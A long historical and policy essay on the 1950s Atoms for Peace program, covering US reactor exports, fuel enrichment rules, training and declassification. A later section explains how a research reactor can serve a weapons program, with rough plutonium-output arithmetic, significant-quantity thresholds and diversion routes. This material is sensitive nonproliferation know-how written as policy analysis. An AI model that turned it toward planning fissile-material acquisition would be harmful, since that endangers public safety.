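Cost was also a concern for reactors abroad. In the National Security Council debate of February 1955, Cutler made his "cruel deception" objection and also warned Eisenhower that most power reactors the United States built abroad would need an American subsidy. Eisenhower answered that reactors might be uneconomic in the United States for some time and still pay in the Andes. Wilson twice raised worries about cost. The first time, Eisenhower replied that atomic submarines were anything but economical and still very valuable, a poor argument for a product that foreign utilities would have to buy. The second time, Eisenhower said impatiently that people in Paris were paying $62 a ton for coal.

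Humphrey warned that pioneering work often goes slowly. Radford thought people overestimated how advanced the United States was in nuclear power, while Strauss thought they underestimated it. The council wanted Strauss's report to compare the cost of building and running reactors with the cost of ordinary power in selected countries.

Eisenhower's reasoning made sense, since a reactor's electricity only has to cost less than the local alternative. But $62 was probably a retail price for household coal, far more than a power company would pay. *Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy as an Instrument in International Relations* (McKinney, 1956) put American coal at $8 a ton for utilities in US industrial centers and $22 or more delivered abroad. Robert McKinney had chaired a citizens' panel on atomic energy for the Joint Committee. The panel estimated that the United States had about 500 years' supply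 of coal at current rates of use, so Americans had little need for nuclear power soon. McKinney wanted to build the demonstration plants in countries short of fuel, where high electricity prices would cover more of the cost. He admitted that none of the experts he worked with could be certain what electricity from the first plants would cost.

McKinney's panel had called for contracts for at least a million kilowatts of capacity abroad, if possible by 1960. That is about the output of one large modern power station. He put the cost at $300 to $350 million, about a third of the military and economic credits the United States had given Yugoslavia in eight years. He also said secrecy was holding up sales. The AEC would not quote its fuel prices abroad because it feared they might reveal how fast it was making weapons material, and without the prices no foreign government could work out what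 a nuclear power station would cost to run. McKinney warned that unless more reactors followed, the world might judge Atoms for Peace "an advertising program without a product". He said only one research reactor with American fuel was then running abroad, the one shown at the Geneva conference and later sold to Switzerland.

### British and Canadian reactors

According to the NRC, American companies wanted to enter the world market while they still had a technical lead, but Britain was building power stations faster. In mid-1958 the 60-megawatt American reactor at Shippingport was producing more electricity than any other single reactor, according to the AEC and State Department progress report forwarded with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. But Britain expected to have about 300 megawatts installed by the end of 1959, with about 1,400 more under construction, which put it ahead of every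 other country. British firms also sold a 200-megawatt station to Italy and a 150-megawatt one to Japan.

Canada was developing a heavy-water reactor. A 20-megawatt prototype was due in 1961, and the government's nuclear company proposed a 200-megawatt station for 1964. Canadian manufacturers bid for one of the Italian contracts and lost, and the three reports list no Canadian sale of a power reactor.

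British and Canadian reactor designs could run on natural uranium, which appealed to governments that did not want to depend on the United States for enriched fuel. American designs needed enriched fuel, but they were more compact and were expected to produce cheaper electricity. Only a country with enrichment plants could sell the fuel, and the United States offered it on generous terms. American officials also saw a security advantage, because countries that bought American reactors and fuel came under American and international inspections. It is hard to tell how much the security argument influenced the policy, since manufacturers wanted the same policy anyway.

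The Americans also wanted access to foreign uranium. A uranium shortage had held back civilian reactors until 1952. The first three cooperation agreements that covered power reactors as well as research, with Britain, Canada and Belgium, took effect on 21 July 1955. Britain had bought ore jointly with the United States in the 1940s, and Canada and the Belgian Congo were important suppliers. This is consistent with a uranium motive, but all three countries also had the skills to use a power reactor. The motive soon faded. In May 1958 the AEC allowed American producers to sell uranium abroad, and by 1960 the world had a surplus.

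### Research reactors sold well

American firms did lead the market for research reactors. By mid-1958 they had built, were building or had contracts for 25 in sixteen countries. A year later, according to the second report Lay forwarded, 17 American research reactors were running abroad and 16 more were under construction. American Machine and Foundry had built or was building six of the 19 reactors that had received American grants by then, for customers including Japan, Israel and West Germany.

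Each grant was $350,000, which covered nearly half the cost of a small reactor in South Vietnam but less than a tenth of the $4.3 million project in Sweden. Many buyers therefore spent a good deal of their own money, so American firms did not owe their lead to grants alone. Still, a research reactor was cheap enough for a government to buy for prestige or training, and nobody expected it to compete with coal.

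Commercial interests also affected the enrichment of exported fuel. In March 1958 the AEC agreed to supply research reactors abroad with uranium enriched up to 90 percent, subject to safeguards and a limit of 8 kilograms of uranium-235 in each core. It did so partly because American manufacturers were having trouble making sound fuel at 20 percent. The change also gave foreign users more efficient reactors, but it put weapons-grade material into civilian trade.

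By October 1960 sales of research reactors were falling. Many countries had the reactors they needed, and others had learned to build their own. Argentina had built a reactor and its fuel by 1958, and it talked of exporting the design for under $100,000. The United States ended its special grant program that June.

### Power reactors did not

The market for power reactors was much smaller. No country announced a new export sale in the first half of 1958. In the following year, an Italian group, SENN, gave a contract to an American company over British, French and Canadian rivals, and an earlier American contract for a second Italian project became firmer. Japan also chose General Electric to build a small demonstration plant. Between July 1959 and October 1960, neither the United States nor Britain sold a single large power reactor.

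According to the NRC, Strauss resisted calls for a small power reactor for export because he feared an accident. If an American reactor in Spain blew up and killed thousands because its operators lacked training, he said, "U.S. prestige would suffer a heavy blow". The economics turned out to be a bigger obstacle to exports than his reluctance.

The largest effort was a joint program with Euratom, the atomic energy community that France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg formed by treaty in 1957. It aimed to have a million kilowatts of American-designed reactors running by 1963, at a cost of up to $350 million. The planners expected the United States to lend up to $135 million of this, sell the fuel on credit, and guarantee, for ten years, a maximum cost for making fuel elements and a minimum life for them. They estimated that the guarantees could cost up to $90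 million. Each side would also put about $50 million into research over five years.

The AEC was willing to pay partly because it believed engineers would have to build several generations of plants before nuclear power could compete in the United States. If Europeans built some of the middle generations, American industry could gain the experience at less cost to the U.S. government. The British complained that the Euratom deal and a separate credit plan for fuel elsewhere put them at an unfair disadvantage, and they urged Washington to avoid a subsidy race. Meanwhile, British companies were seeking partnerships with American firms that could increase their exports.

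In the program's first round, only one final proposal qualified. The last report Lay forwarded identifies it as the 150,000-kilowatt SENN station in southern Italy. That station was already under way before it joined, so the program had reached 15 percent of its target without starting a new plant. The separate credit plan for fuel also had only one customer, the other Italian project.

By 1959 coal was no longer expensive, and Western Europe had far more of it than it could use. Prospectors had found new oil and a large gas field in the Sahara, tensions in the Middle East had eased, and slower growth had reduced the demand for energy. In 1956 European planners had envisioned 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity by 1968, but now they forecast 9.6 million by 1970. Britain moved the target date for its nuclear program from 1965 to 1966, and Soviet plans slipped further. In 1958 the AEC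 had hoped to make nuclear power competitive in friendly countries within five years, but in October 1960 it told the council that this was unlikely.

Cutler was right that power reactors abroad would need subsidies, and in Europe even generous subsidies attracted few buyers. Eisenhower's argument depended on fuel prices that nobody controlled. American water-cooled designs eventually outsold foreign ones by two to one, according to the NRC, but in the 1950s American firms delivered mostly research reactors abroad.

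## How the technology was released

In the 1950s, American companies sold research reactors abroad under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which made the exports legal, and under policy papers by the National Security Council. The papers set out what the government wanted from the exports and what kind of uranium it would release.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

The Act replaced a near-total ban with a system of permits. At home, a company could now apply to the AEC for a license to build and own a reactor. The government still owned all enriched uranium and plutonium, so the company had to lease its fuel. Once its staff had security clearances, the company could also ask to see restricted data needed for civilian work.

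Section 123 of the Act governed foreign sales. No major export could go ahead until the other government had signed an agreement for cooperation, which set out what the two countries would share and for how long. The other government had to guarantee that it would not use American material for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose. It also had to keep to agreed security standards and not pass material or secrets to anyone the agreement did not cover. The President then had to find in writing that the agreement would promote American security without unreasonable risk. Finally, the agreement went to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for thirty days while Congress was in session, but Congress did not have to vote on it. A single agreement could cover years of shipments, whereas the 1951 amendment had required separate approval for each exchange.

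The Act kept the category of restricted data and defined it in much the same way, so new reactor designs were still classified from the start. But Section 142 required the AEC to keep reviewing what it could safely publish. The AEC could also share restricted data on reactors with a government whose agreement allowed it, though not data on how to design or make weapons. According to a joint progress report by the State Department and AEC (1957), only Britain, Canada and Belgium had such agreements in force by early 1957. Their representatives had made 332 classified visits to American nuclear sites, while foreign visitors of all kinds had made 1,224 unclassified ones.

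Until October 1955, American companies needed individual permission to provide even unclassified nuclear services abroad. The AEC then issued a general authorization for unclassified work, which covered more work as the AEC declassified more information.

### Uranium below weapons quality

Before the Act became law, the National Security Council called for the government to set aside some uranium-235 for small reactors and research abroad. Its policy paper, NSC 5431/1, dated 13 August 1954, also called for a program to help selected countries build such reactors, though not with American money. The uranium had to be of less than "weapon quality", a term that had no official definition at the time.

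Atomic Energy Commission staff proposed an answer soon afterward in *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*. They thought uranium enriched to 10 percent or less was safe to export in any amount. Between 10 and 20 percent, they wanted to limit how much any one country could hold, because a weapon was possible in theory but would take "the utmost ingenuity".

A 10 percent limit for everyone would have made the reactors worse. The more advanced American research reactors used uranium enriched to 93 percent. With 20 percent fuel, a similar reactor would need only about 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 and a little more power to supply the same flow of neutrons. With 10 percent fuel, it might need two or three times as much uranium-235. The 20 percent line, which still separates low-enriched from highly enriched uranium, was therefore a compromise between weapons risk and reactor performance.

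The staff's tables show that lower enrichment would also increase plutonium production. A large test reactor would make many times more plutonium on 20 percent fuel than on 93 percent fuel, because the 20 percent fuel would contain much more uranium-238. The amount would still be under a gram a day, and the staff did not comment on it.

### NSC 5507/2

On 12 March 1955, after the debate in which Eisenhower overrode his doubtful advisers, the government issued a revised policy, NSC 5507/2. It aimed to keep the United States ahead in peaceful atomic energy, especially nuclear power, and to develop it in friendly countries as fast as possible. It also aimed to keep those countries united, deny the Soviet Union a success in the field, secure foreign uranium ore, and stop anyone from diverting nuclear material to weapons.

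Moving quickly could conflict with preventing diversion, and the policy tried to reconcile the two by attaching conditions to exports. Exported uranium still had to be below weapons quality. Recipients would ordinarily have to accept accounting and inspection, and to have used fuel reprocessed at American plants or under an acceptable international arrangement.

Two years later the State Department and the AEC judged that the United States was still the acknowledged leader. Their evidence included a trade magazine's poll of 102 people in eleven countries, in which 75 percent put the United States first in peaceful uses generally. Only 52 percent put it first in nuclear power, and 40 percent named Britain. AEC commissioner Thomas Murray dissented from their view of nuclear power. He thought private companies were moving too slowly and wanted the government to build several large reactors at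 once. The poll was too small to be conclusive, but its respondents shared some of his doubts.

The rule on weapons quality did not last. By early 1957 the government was making exceptions for gram quantities used in research and for limited amounts of fuel for materials-testing reactors, which expose metals and fuels to intense radiation. In March 1958 the AEC decided to export 90 percent fuel, which ended the rule for research reactors too. Its staff had foreseen in 1954 that 20 percent fuel would be hard to make. No American reactor then ran on fuel between 10 and 20 percent, and packing in enough of this weaker uranium would require materials that nobody had fully tested.

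A country that wanted the 90 percent fuel had to accept the stricter safeguards in U.S. power-reactor agreements. Until 1958, the exported fuel had been hard to turn into a weapon. After that, safety depended much more on inspectors noticing if any fuel went missing.

### The schools and the libraries

Countries needed trained people to run reactors, so the U.S. government began training them before most countries had ordered one. The *Special Report on the U.S. Interim Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (1954) describes the plans, chiefly a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago that was to open in March 1955. Students would attend lectures, work in laboratories and handle reactors and their components for about seven months. Tuition was about $500. The AEC had the final say on who could attend, and it expected the school to be most useful to South American, Mediterranean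 and Asian countries.

The first course could take up to 20 foreigners. According to the Operations Coordinating Board, 24 American missions abroad were told to invite two nominations each, more than twice as many people as the school could take. A second course that autumn had places for up to 50. By February 1957 the school had graduated 162 students, 116 of them from 34 foreign countries.

The Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies in Tennessee ran a shorter, four-week course that taught scientists with a bachelor's degree to use radioactive isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. The institute planned a special course for up to 32 foreigners in May 1955 and about five foreign places in each regular course after that. Foreign demand must have been higher than planned, because foreigners filled 15 of the 30 places in the course that opened in September 1956.

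Other foreign scientists could spend six to eighteen months with an American research group, and a nine-month course taught the safe handling of radioactive material in industry. For countries with too few trained scientists, the plan first offered a few promising students one or two years of basic science.

Foreign governments were supposed to pay most of the direct costs of training, such as travel, living expenses and tuition. A year with a research group cost about $2,500, not counting travel. Officials expected most governments to pay willingly. If lack of money would keep out someone the officials wanted to train, they planned to use existing aid and exchange programs or private foundations.

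The number of foreign trainees grew quickly. In the year to June 1960, more than 1,100 people from 52 countries took courses or trained on the job at American facilities. By October, about 2,500 foreigners had trained in the United States since the program began, according to the progress report that Lay, the council's executive secretary, forwarded that autumn. Basic training was available elsewhere by then, so the Argonne school dropped it and taught more advanced courses.

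The AEC also planned to give away at least ten technical libraries. Each held about 10,000 research reports, 28 bound volumes of a series on the wartime and postwar work, and summaries of some 50,000 reports and articles. Britain, Canada, Belgium and Japan had received theirs by December 1954, and France had asked for one. The United States wanted the recipients' unclassified papers in return. The libraries contained no secrets, since 42 libraries in the United States had the same collection.

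### Declassification and the Geneva conference

The libraries could hold only what the AEC had agreed to publish, so their usefulness depended on declassification. The AEC carried out two large rounds of declassification in the two years after NSC 5507/2. The first came around the time of the UN conference in Geneva, held from 8 to 20 August 1955.

The United States had proposed the conference, and it released a large amount of technical information there, including papers on reprocessing, which American officials had kept secret since the war. French scientists, who had developed their own methods, also spoke about reprocessing. The United Nations then published the papers. The State Department and the AEC called the conference the program's "greatest concrete accomplishment".

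This release fitted poorly with the rest of the policy. A government that signed an agreement for cooperation had to promise not to make weapons with what it received, and usually had to send its used fuel away for reprocessing, but it could buy the conference papers without promising anything. Anyone who wanted to reprocess fuel still had to build a plant with thick shielding and remotely operated equipment, because used fuel is intensely radioactive. The published knowledge saved later builders a good deal of research, though, and the United States could not take it back.

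In December 1956, the United States, Britain and Canada announced a second round of declassification, under a revised version of the guide they jointly used to decide what to keep secret. The AEC planned to finish declassifying the documents by 1 April 1957, releasing all the information essential to designing, building and operating civilian power reactors. Uranium enrichment technology and weapon designs stayed secret.

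The main practical gain was speed, because a government that wanted to cooperate on power reactors no longer had to negotiate security arrangements first. The United States had negotiated power-reactor agreements with eight countries by early 1957 and was discussing them with more than a dozen others.

Besides publishing information about reprocessing, the United States agreed in 1958 to advise on a $12 million pilot reprocessing plant at Mol, Belgium, a joint project of twelve European countries.

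### Reactor grants and exported fuel

The original plan required each foreign government to pay for its own research reactor. AEC staff had estimated in 1954 that a small reactor would cost about $300,000 and take a year to build, while a large materials-testing reactor would cost $6 million and take two and a half years. Buildings and fuel cost extra, and even a small reactor needed four to six operators on each shift. Many countries the program was meant to impress could not easily afford this.

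In June 1955, Eisenhower offered friendly countries $350,000 grants, which could cover at most half the cost of a research reactor. The United States paid each grant only when the reactor was finished. By October 1960 it had promised 22 grants and paid six. Some countries had no proper organization for designing and building a reactor, or had set unrealistic schedules. In others, officials expected trouble finding enough work for the reactor once it ran. But they singled out the reactor in Munich as a success. Its staff were doing useful research and had trained a team from Israel to operate a similar reactor.

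The government also set aside much more uranium. In late 1954 AEC staff thought 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough to start the program, since it could supply between three and about fifty facilities, depending on their design. The President later raised the amount for use abroad to 20,000 kilograms. The joint State Department and AEC report dates this to 22 February 1955, but the year was almost certainly 1956, when Eisenhower announced the release of 40,000 kilograms, half of it for other countries. In March 1955 the council's policy still used the phrase "limited amounts".

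In November 1956 Eisenhower approved the terms for selling reactor fuel abroad. Uranium enriched to 20 percent would cost about $16 per gram of uranium-235, down from $25. The United States would buy back the plutonium that foreign reactors made from American fuel, at $12 a gram, and use it only for peaceful purposes. It also promised to supply fuel for about as long as a reactor could run economically, because lenders would not finance a power station that might run out of fuel.

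By early 1957 the government had committed about 11,200 of the 20,000 kilograms, including 5,000 for the new International Atomic Energy Agency. But by mid-October 1960 the United States had shipped only about 825 kilograms of uranium-235 abroad under its agreements with other countries, roughly 4 percent of the amount set aside. Few power reactors had sold, and research reactors need little fuel.

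### How many agreements and reactors

The United States moved quickly and had negotiated 43 agreements by early 1957, most of which covered only research. By then, American companies had sold sixteen research reactors in at least ten countries, from Denmark and Greece to Brazil and Japan.

The United States had 41 agreements in force with 39 countries in October 1960, in addition to those with Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The number had barely changed because officials had begun steering smaller programs toward the agency. They let the agreements with Chile, Colombia, Lebanon and Pakistan expire, and extended six others for only two years. Finland and Yugoslavia were due to receive American research reactors through the agency, without agreements of their own.

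By mid-1959, 17 American research reactors were running abroad, less than half the number of agreements signed. A government could sign an agreement at little expense and enjoy the good publicity, but running a reactor took money and several years of work.

### Japan, from request to reactor

A government that wanted a research reactor had to apply to the AEC through the State Department, preferably in Washington, and no reactor or fuel could leave the United States until an agreement for cooperation existed. Japan went through the whole procedure in under three years. It received its technical library in late 1954, and its agreement, which covered only research, took effect on 27 December 1955.

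Japan could then deal directly with American manufacturers. It ordered its first reactor from Atomics International, which sold a small design known as a "water boiler". The reactor ran on a solution of uranium in water, held in a steel vessel, and needed only about a kilogram of uranium-235. The AEC usually leased enriched fuel to foreign research reactors instead of selling it. The Japanese reactor started up in August 1957, twenty months after the agreement took effect. AEC staff had predicted it would take about a year if Americans did the building.

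Japan had also ordered a heavy-water research reactor from American Machine and Foundry. A Japanese project with an American grant, probably this reactor, fell more than a year behind schedule. American officials blamed much of the delay on the manufacturers.

By mid-1958, the two governments had negotiated a broader ten-year agreement to replace the first. It covered several research reactors, three experimental power reactors and a full-scale one. Japan had asked for 7,000 kilograms of uranium-235, partly to power two oil tankers. The United States agreed to 2,700 because it would only supply projects with firm plans. That was still more than a thousand times what Japan's first reactor needed.

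### Inspection rights

Each agreement for cooperation included a promise of peaceful use. The fuller agreements for power reactors also let the AEC review reactor designs, require records and reports, and inspect places that held American material. If the other government broke the terms, the United States could stop supplying it and demand the return of American fuel. Apart from pressure over money, trade or future fuel, the United States had no reliable way to enforce that demand.

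The United States hardly used these rights in the first few years. According to the State Department and AEC, by early 1957 the United States had not carried out any inspections under its agreements or sent a sizable amount of enriched uranium to any one country. The officials admitted that they had not yet worked out how inspections would run. They also noticed that NSC 5507/2 aimed to prevent the diversion of material "provided to other countries", which left out plutonium made in foreign reactors. They now thought this plutonium might be the more important problem. Soviet negotiators had made much the same point in 1954.

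By mid-1958 AEC teams had inspected the start-up and early operation of six American-built reactors abroad without difficulty, according to the report Lay forwarded that year. The AEC was also studying tamper-proof instruments because it doubted that it could recruit and train enough inspectors for the whole world. In October 1960 American safeguards covered 62 facilities in 23 countries, with more than 20,000 kilograms of uranium fuel and 365 tons of heavy water. Most of that fuel was uranium-238, so the total is not comparable to the 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 set aside for export.

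The inspection rights that the United States required varied among its partners. Euratom ran its own inspections under principles that both sides had to accept, and the United States could end the joint program if Euratom did not follow them. Officials expected other countries to complain about this, but they thought close ties through NATO justified it. Some exports carried no inspection rights. In the 1950s the United States sold India heavy water for a reactor that Canada supplied, with only a promise of peaceful use.

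## How a civilian research reactor can serve a weapons program

A government can use a civilian research reactor to help build a bomb in four ways. It can extract the plutonium that forms in the reactor's fuel. If the fuel is highly enriched uranium, it can divert the fuel. It can move people who learned their skills at the reactor into weapons work. It can also cite the reactor to justify buying equipment that would otherwise look suspicious. The American agreements for cooperation of the 1950s dealt mainly with plutonium and uranium, which inspectors can measure.

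### How much material matters

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a measure called the significant quantity to judge how much missing material would be serious. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (HEU), an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

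These figures allow for losses in processing, so a bomb could contain less. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that people often mistake them for a minimum, and that the U.S. Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money. The 8-kilogram figure therefore partly reflects the agency's budget, and a reactor that makes less than that in a year may still make enough plutonium for a bomb.

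### Estimating a reactor's plutonium

How much plutonium a reactor can make depends heavily on its thermal power, the rate at which it produces heat. Each fission releases both heat and neutrons, so doubling the heat output roughly doubles the neutrons available for uranium-238 to absorb. Dreicer, who studied a North Korean research reactor without access to its detailed operating data, explains that power and running time are enough for a rough estimate of plutonium production.

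For a reactor fueled with natural uranium, the usual estimate is:

plutonium in grams ≈ thermal power in megawatts × days at full power × 1 gram per megawatt-day

A megawatt-day is the heat that a one-megawatt reactor produces in a day. One gram of plutonium per megawatt-day is a rounded and slightly high estimate. Figures for an early Soviet production reactor in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* imply 0.7 to 1 gram.

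A 40-megawatt reactor that runs for 300 days a year would make 40 × 300 × 1 = 12,000 grams, or 12 kilograms, of plutonium, which is one and a half significant quantities. Iran began building a reactor of this size and type near the city of Arak, and the United States Institute of Peace's *Iran Fact File* puts its likely output at about 10 kilograms a year. Reactors also stand idle at times. *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* estimates that CIRUS, the 40-megawatt reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test, had produced 342 kilograms by 2008. That averages a little under 8 kilograms a year, or about one significant quantity.

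By the same arithmetic, a reactor that operates 320 days a year needs a power of 25 megawatts to make 8 kilograms in that year. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, in *Safeguards at research reactors* (1996), report that studies for the IAEA reached the same threshold, and the agency gives extra scrutiny to reactors above it. At the time, the IAEA inspected about 180 research reactors and critical assemblies, which are test setups that run at almost no power. Only about ten exceeded 25 megawatts, and most ran at 10 megawatts or less.

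By this measure, most civilian research reactors are poor sources of plutonium. But the threshold assumes 8 kilograms of plutonium produced in a single year. With the American figure of 4 kilograms, it would fall to about 12.5 megawatts, and a smaller reactor can accumulate plutonium over several years. Djamel Tadjer, a senior inspector quoted by the IAEA, said that a reactor's low power does not make it a low concern.

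### Why the fuel matters

The pool reactor is a very common type of research reactor. Its small core sits at the bottom of a deep pool of ordinary water, which cools the fuel, slows the neutrons and shields the staff. The United States supplied Iran with a 5-megawatt pool reactor in Tehran under Atoms for Peace. Its fuel today is 19.75 percent enriched, just under the limit for low-enriched uranium.

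The estimate of one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day is far too high for a pool reactor using 19.75 percent enriched fuel. In *A Win-Win Solution for Iran's Arak Reactor*, Ahmad, von Hippel and colleagues at Princeton calculate that a 20-megawatt reactor of this kind makes 0.7 kilograms in a 300-day year, while the one-gram estimate would give 6 kilograms. The pool reactor's fuel has about four atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, compared with about 140 in natural uranium, so far fewer neutrons go into making plutonium.

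| Reactor | Fuel | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-megawatt pool reactor | 19.75% enriched | about 0.18 kg | about 45 years |
| 20-megawatt pool reactor | 19.75% enriched | about 0.7 kg | about 11 years |
| 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor | natural uranium | about 10–12 kg | 8–10 months |

The 5-megawatt reactor's figure is a quarter of the 20-megawatt reactor's. All three figures leave out plutonium that someone might make by placing extra uranium in or around the core, and inspectors have to rule that out too.

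Reactors differ greatly in how much plutonium they make because of their power and whether they use natural uranium. Heavy water matters mainly because it makes natural uranium usable. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that the Arak reactor, if it kept its heavy water but ran at 20 megawatts on uranium enriched to 5 percent, would make no more plutonium than a pool reactor of the same power. It would also be at least as good for research as the original design. In a natural-uranium core, uranium-238 absorbs nearly all the spare neutrons, leaving few for experiments or medical isotopes, so designers have to make the reactor large. A core enriched to 5 percent could supply as many useful neutrons at 10 megawatts as the original core at 40.

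A country that can buy enriched fuel therefore has little scientific reason to choose a large natural-uranium reactor. Of nine isotope-producing reactors of 10 to 30 megawatts begun since 1980, eight are pool reactors. The World Nuclear Association's *Research Reactors* counts only about ten research reactors that use heavy water. A government might still want a natural-uranium reactor to avoid depending on a foreign supplier for fuel. But India, Israel and Pakistan have all made plutonium for weapons in reactors of this type.

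A 1991 dispute over a reactor in Algeria shows how much plutonium output depends on a reactor's power and fuel. The United States discovered that China was building a heavy-water reactor there and estimated that its power could be 50 megawatts. At that power, using natural uranium, it could have made 10 to 13 kilograms of plutonium a year. China answered that the reactor's power was 15 megawatts and that its fuel would be 3 percent enriched. American officials then calculated an output of slightly less than 1 kilogram a year. The crisis ended once the parties also agreed to IAEA inspections.

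Iran accepted a similar solution for Arak in the nuclear agreement of 2015. The agreement, as published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), required a new design that would "minimise the production of plutonium". In Ahmad and colleagues' reconstruction, the original core would have held 10 tons of natural uranium dioxide. The new one was to hold about 350 kilograms, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Arak Nuclear Complex*.

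### Why reprocessing is the narrow point

Plutonium must be separated from used reactor fuel in a reprocessing plant before it can be used in a bomb. Reprocessing is the hardest step on the plutonium route to explain as part of a research program, because a research reactor can operate without it. The reactor's used fuel can stay in a cooling pool or go back to the supplier.

Many of the controls on plutonium therefore focus on this step, as the American reprocessing condition of 1955 did. The American offer to buy back plutonium was a weaker control, because 8 kilograms would bring only $96,000, a small sum for a government that wanted a bomb. Under an interim deal in 2013, Iran promised not to separate plutonium or build a plant that could. Carl Robichaud argues in the magazine Asterisk that plants producing HEU or plutonium need special scrutiny, because the supply of those materials limits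 a country trying to build a bomb.

Reprocessing is a much weaker barrier once a country has a plant. The IAEA assumes that a country with the necessary plants already working would take one to three months to turn used fuel into finished metal parts. A country can also let used fuel pile up for years and separate the plutonium later. According to Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, the large stocks of used fuel at about 15 inspected research reactors were a particular concern in 1996.

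The Geneva papers of 1955 had also lowered this barrier a little. Ahmad and colleagues thought a small secret plant was possible in theory but saw no evidence that Iran was building one.

### Taking the fuel itself

A government with unused HEU fuel does not need to reprocess it, because the uranium is already highly enriched. Recovering that uranium takes much less specialized equipment than handling used fuel. The IAEA estimates that turning unused HEU compounds into metal parts takes one to three weeks.

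The main obstacle is that a government that seized the fuel from one small reactor would usually have much less than a significant quantity. The AEC's 1958 limit of 8 kilograms of uranium-235 in each exported core was about a third of a significant quantity. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) lists 5 kilograms of HEU for Apsara, an Indian research reactor, which is a fifth of a significant quantity at most.

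But reactors need fresh fuel, and a site may hold spare and used fuel as well as the core. In 1996, about 20 inspected research reactors were using more than one significant quantity of HEU or other material directly usable in a weapon. Jessica Varnum wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 2013 that suppliers eventually sent HEU to nearly 50 countries. The American share, more than 25 tons, would be about a thousand significant quantities if it were all uranium-235. The true number is lower because HEU can be as little as 20 percent uranium-235. The material was also spread over many sites.

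Highly enriched fuel produces less plutonium, so when the AEC moved from 20 percent to 90 percent fuel, it reduced the risk from plutonium but increased the risk that the fuel itself would be used in a weapon. For small reactors this was a bad trade. A 5-megawatt pool reactor on 19.75 percent fuel needs about 45 years to make a significant quantity of plutonium. Three cores of 90 percent fuel at the AEC's limit would contain 24 kilograms of uranium-235 on arrival, which is almost a significant quantity. Engineers later solved much of the problem of making good 20 percent fuel, and between 2001 and 2010 they converted 20 research reactors from weapons-grade fuel to 19.75 percent.

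### Trained people

The IAEA defines significant quantities of nuclear material but has no comparable measure for knowledge. At a research reactor, physicists, chemists and engineers learn to run a chain reaction, handle radioactive material and work with used fuel. In *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors*, a 2016 report from American national laboratories, Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon note that scientists at these sites often train and experiment on other parts of the nuclear fuel cycle too.

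Between 1991 and 2010, the UN Security Council received reports that six countries had broken their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Reid and colleagues found that many of these cases involved the misuse of research reactors, including secret laboratory-scale experiments in separating plutonium, though these violations were usually not the main reason for the report. Such experiments produce too little plutonium for a bomb, but they give staff experience that a weapons program can use.

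Iran's experience with Arak suggests that skills can matter even when suppliers refuse to sell a reactor. In the 1990s Iran secretly approached at least four foreign suppliers for a heavy-water reactor, and they repeatedly turned it down. According to NTI, Iran then got technical help from unidentified foreign experts and began building its own.

A supplier can demand its material back but cannot take back training. Most of the about 2,500 foreigners who had trained in the United States by 1960 probably never worked on weapons, and hospitals and power stations needed many of the same skills. The six cases cannot show how often training leads to a weapons program, because they leave out all the countries that ran reactors without starting one. Estimating that requires a statistical comparison of countries that received help with countries that did not.

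### A peaceful reason to buy

A civilian reactor also gives a government an innocent explanation for some sensitive purchases. One example is the hot cell, a shielded chamber in which an operator uses mechanical arms to handle radioactive material. *La recherche sous contrôle* (Mutluer, 2019), an article in the IAEA's magazine, explains that laboratories mostly use hot cells to separate isotopes for medicine. Laboratories can also use the cells to extract small amounts of plutonium from research reactor fuel. A government without a reactor would find it harder to justify buying hot cells.

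Iraq went much further, running a large secret weapons program alongside its open, inspected nuclear research, partly at nearby sites, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1995 report to Congress, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Outsiders learned the program's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The open research gave Iraq a legitimate reason to employ nuclear specialists and deal with foreign suppliers, while inspectors looked mainly at what Iraq had declared.

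An open nuclear program can also expose a secret one, since it brings in inspectors and foreign scientists. Reid and colleagues think inspectors can learn a good deal about the rest of a country's nuclear work from activity at a research reactor. A civilian purpose is also a more convincing cover for some purchases than for others. More than 50 countries operate research reactors, so a small pool reactor attracts little attention, but Algeria's reactor caused a diplomatic crisis because American officials thought it was too large for its stated purpose.

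## India, the CIRUS reactor and the 1974 test

India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied as foreign aid. People often call the reactor American, probably because of its name. CIRUS stands for Canada-India Reactor, and the "US" refers to the heavy water that the United States sold India to run it. India promised both countries that it would use their contributions only for peaceful purposes, but neither obtained the right to check.

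### Bhabha's program and the Canadian offer

Homi Bhabha, a physicist who had trained at Cambridge, led India's nuclear program from its start until his death in 1966. War kept him from returning to Europe in 1939, and in 1944 he persuaded the trust of his late uncle, the industrialist Dorabji Tata, to pay for a physics institute, which opened the next year. In January 1947, Jawaharlal Nehru, who became prime minister when India gained independence later that year, told Indian scientists that atomic energy could be used for war or peace and that India would develop it "to the fullest".

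Sarkar (2022), in *Ploughshares and Swords*, argues that Bhabha and Nehru wanted above all to keep their freedom of action. They dealt with several countries at once and favored technology that could serve both development and defense. Bhabha got designs from Britain for India's first reactor, a small pool type called Apsara, and signed a research agreement with France. In 1954 he wrote to Edwin Plowden, head of Britain's atomic energy authority, asking for help with a heavy-water reactor of about 5 megawatts and offering to sell Britain 100 tons of thorium nitrate. India had a great deal of thorium, which reactors can turn into fuel, but Plowden was not eager to supply the reactor.

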